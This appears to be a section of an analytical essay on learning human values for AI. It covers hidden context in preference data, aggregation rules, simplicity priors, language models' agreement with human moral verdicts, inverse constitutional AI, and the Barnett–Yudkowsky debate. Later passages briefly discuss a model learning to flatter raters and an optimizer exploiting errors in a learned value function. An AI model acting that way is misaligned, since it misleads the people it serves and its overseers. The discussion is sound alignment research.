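With unlimited data from this example, the best-fitting scores would predict that about 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, although 60 per cent prefer A. Everyone prefers B to C, and a single set of scores can reflect that only by raising B's score relative to A's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but does not appear in the training data, such as who is answering, what mood they are in or which instructions they received.

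B isn't necessarily the wrong choice. Suppose we could measure how much each group benefits from each response. Both sets of figures below fit the rankings:

| Response | First case: majority, minority | Average | Second case: majority, minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 6.0 | 10, 8 | 9.2 |
| B | 9, 10 | 9.4 | 1, 10 | 4.6 |
| C | 0, 5 | 2.0 | 0, 9 | 3.6 |

People would make the same comparisons in both cases, even though B is best on average in the first and A is best in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always find the option with the highest average benefit. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes it mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but a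 few could lose their chance of a degree.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" suggests that a machine should learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The paper tests this on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The response itself explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent with the harmlessness data alone, but 53 per cent with the two combined. This drop showed that the combined data lacked information that affected people's choices.

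They then ranked responses by the low end of each range, so a response had to do reasonably well by both standards. With one version of the method, this reduced the rate at which the scores favoured a harmful response to a trick prompt from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent. The rate with standard training was 25.1 per cent.

### Finding out what a disagreement means

A wide range of scores shows that answers vary but not why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split between two options could arise in very different ways:

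| What lies behind the even split | Two people disagree (%) | One person answers differently when asked again (%) | People decline to choose, if allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the options | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half firmly favour each option | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50 | 50 | 100 |

When anonymous answers to a forced choice split evenly, the split alone doesn't show why. Asking the same people again shows whether their views are firm, and letting them decline to choose shows whether they have a preference. A machine should respond differently in each case. If people are wavering, it can average out the noise. If they hold firm but opposite views, it may need to treat them differently from one another, and if they have no preference, it could ask for more information.

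The method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their memory of the first. Philosophers who remember their answer about the footbridge may repeat it to be consistent, which would make their view look firmer than it is. The researchers also tested the method only on artificial data.

Comparing two options at a time can hide the groups that people belong to. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports, citing a proof, that finding these groups requires rankings of at least three options. For example, suppose half of one population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair of options splits both populations evenly, even though nobody ranks B last in the first and nobody ranks A last in the second.

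Even a machine that knew everyone's values exactly would need a rule for combining them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between health proposals that affected three equal groups differently. In one example, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Savings for each group ($) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
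| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the savings favours the second proposal, while multiplying them favours the third, because a very small number reduces the whole product. When the two methods gave different answers, people strongly preferred the result of multiplying. Both rules can be written in one line, so a simplicity prior barely helps to choose between them.

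Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that the weights given to moral theories should depend on the situation, which is a further problem for weighting theories by how many people support them. A small firefighting robot, for example, may be bad at predicting distant consequences, so it should rely less on utilitarianism when an action's value depends on them. But adjusting the weights separately for each action can lead it to choose an action that scores lower than another under every theory. Suppose two actions score 10 and 8 under a utilitarian theory, and 3 and 2 under a deontological one. If utilitarianism gets a weight of 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, and deontology gets the rest, the totals are 3.7 and 5. The second action wins although the first scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil think this shows the limits of combining theories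 without regard to context. It could also be a reason not to use different weights for different actions.

### Predicting judgments, choosing values and writing rules by hand

Someone who recommends simplicity in value learning could be making any of these claims:

- A simplicity prior helps a machine predict people's judgments.
- A simplicity prior helps a machine decide what is valuable.
- Programmers can safely write a short moral rule into a machine.

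Disagreement is hardly any evidence against using a simplicity prior to predict people's moral judgments. The learner needs more examples if those judgments are complex, and extra bits to record who thinks what if people also differ from one another, but neither is a reason to stop preferring the shorter of two rules that predict equally well. Prediction would suffer if the learner had too few examples or if new cases were unlike the old ones.

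Using the prior to decide what is valuable is harder to defend. In the 2011 exchange about reflection, one participant suggested that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts but not to values. This resembles Carlsmith's worry that there may be nothing to check simple values against. If people still reject the experience machine, hedonism has failed to predict their judgments, but a hedonist can reply that those judgments are wrong.

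We sometimes use simplicity to work out what people want. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives very little, always in public, and to charities that achieve nothing. It is simpler to suppose that he wants to look generous than to explain each of these facts separately. But this conclusion about his motives doesn't tell a machine whether to help him look generous or become the person he says he is. He might choose the second if he thought about it.

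People can also value simplicity itself. Nina would give up five verdicts to keep a short rule, and a machine acting for her might reasonably do the same. Omar wouldn't, so the machine would need a different reason to impose her preference on him. Disagreement counts somewhat against this use of the prior because it shows that careful people differ about how much simplicity should matter, though it doesn't show that Nina is wrong.

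The probability that a moral rule is correct also doesn't settle what to do. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. Suppose two moral rules fit all the available verdicts but disagree about testing a drug on people without their consent. The rule that permits the test is ten bits shorter, so the prior favours it by 1,024 to 1. If wrongly permitting the test would do a million units of harm and wrongly forbidding it would do one, then permitting it has an expected harm of about 976 units and forbidding it about one. The machine should therefore forbid the test, even though it assigns the permitting rule a probability of about 99.9%.

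Moral disagreement counts most heavily against writing a short moral rule into a machine by hand. In the 2020 survey, no family of moral theories had the support of more than 37 per cent of philosophers, so whichever one the programmers chose, most philosophers would think it was the wrong one. Even if human values are simple and a short correct theory exists, programmers who can't tell which theory it is can't safely make it a machine's permanent goal.

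Programmers who like a particular rule could instead give it a higher prior probability. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between that rule and a longer rival, and expects 5 per cent of verdicts to be mistakes. If the next four verdicts on which the rules disagree all match the rival, the odds against the programmers' rule become about 130,000 to 1. If the programmers had given their rule a probability of 1, no number of verdicts could have lowered that probability.

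## What language models reveal about how compressible human values are

Philosophers' disagreement is indirect evidence about how complex human values are, because a short theory might exist that nobody has found or accepted. Language models allow a more direct test, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the right theory. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and companies usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers can give it moral cases, compare its verdicts with people's, and see how much extra instruction it needs to match them.

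The results can be expressed in bits. If a model predicts yes-or-no verdicts correctly with probability a, and its mistakes follow no pattern, someone who already has the model needs this many more bits per verdict to record what people said:

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

The uncertainty left in a two-way moral verdict after a model predicts it is 1 bit if the model is only guessing, 0.50 bits if it is right 89 per cent of the time, and 0.08 bits if it is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that scores 89 per cent therefore leaves about half the information in the verdicts unexplained. Some of that half may be impossible to predict, because people disagree with one another.

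### How well models match people's verdicts

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested both kinds of agreement on the same 500 short cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions that researchers often use to test models. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time, and any two people agreed 88 per cent of the time.

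These figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority of three annotators is more consistent than one annotator. If the annotators were interchangeable, a new one would match the majority between 88 and 93 per cent of the time. It would be near 88 if the disagreements came from a few evenly divided cases, and near 93 if they were spread thinly over all the cases. The models were therefore about as good as one more annotator, or slightly worse.

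They did best on everyday questions of right and wrong (91 to 94 per cent) and less well on justice (82 to 88 per cent). The smaller Gemma 12B matched 78.5 per cent of verdicts overall, but was barely better than chance at judging which of two outcomes was better for people's welfare.

Models do much worse when people are unsure. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested models on scenarios where people often hesitated, and the best model's agreement with people was only 0.65. Several leading models gave confident answers even when they disagreed with the human consensus. Results also depend on which cases researchers select. According to *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an earlier study that found models better than people at identifying moral values had kept only the less ambiguous cases.

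A model can also match the majority verdict while differing greatly from the spread of human opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of people find an act acceptable and a model calls it acceptable every time. A test of majority verdicts counts this as a perfect match. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead compares the two proportions, which here differ by 40 percentage points.

When people or models judged an everyday act wrong, Machidon and colleagues also asked them to choose their reasons from ten principles adapted from Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. The overlap between two answers is the number of principles in both divided by the number in at least one, so "harm" and "harm and respect" overlap by 0.5. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of the leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

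The researchers conclude that matching people's verdicts doesn't show that a model relies on the same moral grounds. But people also differed a good deal in their reasons, though they usually reached the same verdict. Philosophers similarly agree more about many cases than about theories. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts, in people or in models. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found a similar gap in judgments of whistleblowers. Models broadly reproduced people's ratings of character, but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did.

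### Compressing choices into principles

A model with billions of adjustable numbers is not a short moral theory, even if it predicts verdicts well. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to extract something shorter. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for a list that would reproduce them:

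1. A model looks at individual choices and proposes principles that might explain them, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and says which answer it favours or that it isn't relevant.
4. The program keeps the principles that best match people's choices, up to a fixed number.

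A model then receives the list and tries to reconstruct the choices. In one test, the researchers generated 30 choices from three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The method recovered 87 per cent of these choices on average. Allowing more than five principles helped little.

The principles' contribution was harder to measure with real choices. The researchers extracted a list from 65 choices and tested it on 65 others. The model did about as well without any list, presumably because it had already learned from its training what people tend to prefer. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. The model's answers matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a list and 66 per cent with one.

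This shows that the list changed the model's judgments, but the compression isn't impressive. A model that matches 27 per cent of the reversed choices matches about 73 per cent of the originals. Swapping the model's usual answers would have recovered about 73 per cent of the reversed choices, more than the list did.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote three principles for each of two individual users, from 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped the model predict that user's choices but not the other's. However, nine choices between two answers contain at most nine bits, far fewer than three English sentences take. The researchers also had too few choices to test the lists on new ones.

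Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested lists of up to 30 principles with six models and three sets of choices. A model using the original method's list correctly predicted 64.5 per cent of new choices on average, and an improved method raised this to 65.5 per cent. At 65 per cent, the list and the model together save only about 0.07 bits per choice. If each of the 30 principles took 50 bits to state, the list would need to cover about 23,000 choices before it saved more bits than it used, even if the model contributed nothing to the saving.

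The list of principles probably doesn't account for all of the accuracy. It doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict, so the model has to decide. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the model's decision with a simple count of how many principles favoured each answer, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 60.7 per cent, and the two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of choices. With the improved principles, counting did almost as well as the model, but the two still disagreed on more than a fifth of choices. Ross's list of duties also leaves the weighing to judgment.

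Findeis and colleagues call their lists a "lossy" compression, meaning nobody can recover all the original choices from them. They also note that different lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that the people who made the choices may have followed none of them.

### Why people choose differently

A score of 65 per cent looks less poor if people often disagree with each other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers left out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

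The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes. One disagreement could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors | 14 | 24 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20 | 0 |
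| Whether to answer or refuse | 5 | 4 |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4 | 4 |

Most of these disagreements come from taste or ambiguity. If someone asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database, one rater may want it to describe itself and another to behave like one. They have read the request differently but may have the same values. Disagreements about safety and refusals are more likely to involve moral values, but they were rare in HelpSteer2. The samples were small, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately.

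*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as a rater's lapse of attention, from differences that come from people's beliefs and experiences. Better instructions can reduce noise, but they shouldn't make people with different beliefs give the same answer.

These results limit what we can learn from constitutions about human values. A list extracted from chatbot ratings mostly describes what people like in a piece of writing. A short list that predicted every rating perfectly could still leave out freedom, friendship and most of the other things Frankena listed.

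### What the model already contains

Suppose we give a model a ten-word principle to prefer the kinder answer, and the model then predicts people's choices well. The principle can be short because the model has already learned what people call kind. Most of the information is in the model, just as a language that prints *Hamlet* from a single symbol has the play stored in its interpreter. The model's success would show that K(V|W), the extra description needed given a model of the world, may be small, but K(V) could still be large.

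Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about which answer it favoured only 72 per cent of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 80 per cent of the time when it applied the same principle again. This is some evidence that different models interpret the same words differently, though part of the disagreement is noise.

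A model sets an upper limit on K(V) for the verdicts it gets right, since its file is a program that produces them. The limit is very loose. Gemma 12B has 12 billion parameters, which take up about 190 billion bits at 16 bits each, and most of them have nothing to do with morality. The human genome contains about six billion bits. If people's basic motives come from the genome, as Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument suggests, a model thirty times larger has plenty of room for them. A model of a few million bits that matched people's verdicts would be much stronger evidence of simplicity.

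Values may also be easier to predict than they look because many of them follow from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's presumed interest in staying healthy. His proposed formula adds an outcome's own value to the difference it makes to everything else the person values:

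V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much someone values o for its own sake. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Her expected loss from flu falls from 20 to 5, an impact of 15. If she values the injection itself at −2, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth −2. A learner that recorded only her choice to be vaccinated might infer that she enjoys injections, while one that had learned her reason for it could also predict that she would wash her hands during an outbreak.

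De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His argument is convincing for things people want as a means to something else. A model of the world links scorpions to health, so nobody has to specify a separate value for each animal that might be in the bedroom. But the thesis that human values are complex is about r, and the argument doesn't show that r is simple. De Font-Reaulx himself says that the evidence counts against reducing r to pleasure and pain.

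### Barnett's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people who had written about the complexity of value began to debate what its success meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should now think that aligning AI with human values is easier than they had previously thought.

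Barnett's claim was about building a function that people could inspect and use, and that would score outcomes about as well as an ordinary person could. He accepted that the institute's writers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. He quoted several passages in which the writers had called building such a function difficult, and Arbital had named the complexity of value as a central reason. In a 2017 talk, Soares had called a scene from the film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

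GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought that programmers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and use its answer to score that outcome. He concluded that complexity of value means only that an AI has to learn values instead of having programmers write them out.

Yudkowsky thought this misread the argument. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), one of his essays in dispute, describes a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine may grant this by throwing her out. Yudkowsky later added a note that the essay was about how much information human values contain, and that the machine wasn't an AI.

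In a 2024 reply, Yudkowsky suggested that a system might need about 13,333 bits in its preferences before people could safely give it great power. The exact number didn't matter to him, as long as it was between a hundred and a billion. The essay did not say that supplying these bits would be hard, and people might even supply them by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions. But a system can have all this information in its beliefs, and predict exactly what people would say about the mother, without wanting to save her.

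Yudkowsky is right on the narrow question of complexity. The thesis on Arbital is about how much information an AI's preferences must contain, and a short program that asks GPT-4 what is good still needs GPT-4 to run. A very short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, but that wouldn't prove that human values are simple.

But Barnett is right that the thesis now matters less in practice. Nobody had to write out the 13,333 bits, because models picked up much of this information while learning to predict text. A model can also answer far more questions than a stranger on the phone, so developers can use it throughout another system's training. One participant in the discussion added that people had expected an AI to become dangerously capable before it could understand human values. If understanding comes first, developers can try to train an AI to act on that understanding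 while the AI is still fairly safe.

Barnett also replied that language models do more than predict what people want, since they generally carry out instructions as people intend. He asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to be before the misunderstandings described in his essay began to appear. The question is fair because, without an answer, no observation of present models could count against the theory.

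The two sides also set different standards. Barnett asked for a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment, which a model can learn from the judgments people make today. Such a function may not be good enough as a goal for a powerful optimizer, which searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one plan in a million is excellent, and a model recognises every excellent plan but also wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as excellent. The model judges 99.99 per cent of plans correctly, yet only about 1 per cent of the plans it rates as excellent really are.

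### Copied biases and unfamiliar cases

A model trained on people's ratings may learn what raters like instead of what they value. The two are often the same, but a flattering answer can get a high rating without helping anyone. Even if K(V|W) is small, a description of what raters will approve of might be shorter still, and a simplicity prior would then favour it until the learner was trained on cases where the two differed.

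Findeis and colleagues found signs of this in people's ratings. In two datasets, choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched people's choices about 57 per cent of the time. In another, choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 73 per cent of the choices where that rule applied. Few people care about numbered lists for their own sake, so reproducing this preference improves a model's predictions of the ratings but not its description of human values.

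Models also learn from some people more than others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly by educated Americans. The survey also reports that larger models broadly match worldwide opinion about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, but turn people's moderate preferences into nearly absolute ones. Their judgments also change with the language of the question. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models put more weight than the average American on the moral concerns typical of liberals, and less on those typical of conservatives. More capable models differed more from the average, though the study compared them with only one sample of people.

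A model's preferences can be much easier to summarise than those of the people it learned from. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, GPT-5.1 compared 144 teaching scenarios in pairs. A statistical model that gave each scenario an average score, with some random variation, predicted about 93 per cent of the 10,296 comparisons. The study's human experts agreed on only 29 of the 48 educational principles behind those scenarios. GPT-5.1 also favoured emotional responsiveness, while only one of 17 experts preferred that an AI give emotional support directly instead of referring the student to a person. Anyone who measured the complexity of human values from the model's answers would miss most of this disagreement.

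Most tests use cases that resemble ones people have already written about. Machidon and colleagues collected new verdicts, but ETHICS has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its cases during training. We can't infer from a high score on ETHICS how a model would judge a technology that nobody has invented. De Font-Reaulx expects statistical prediction to be least reliable for outcomes without precedent. He proposes instead using people's more basic values to infer what they would want, which works only if the model has identified those values correctly.
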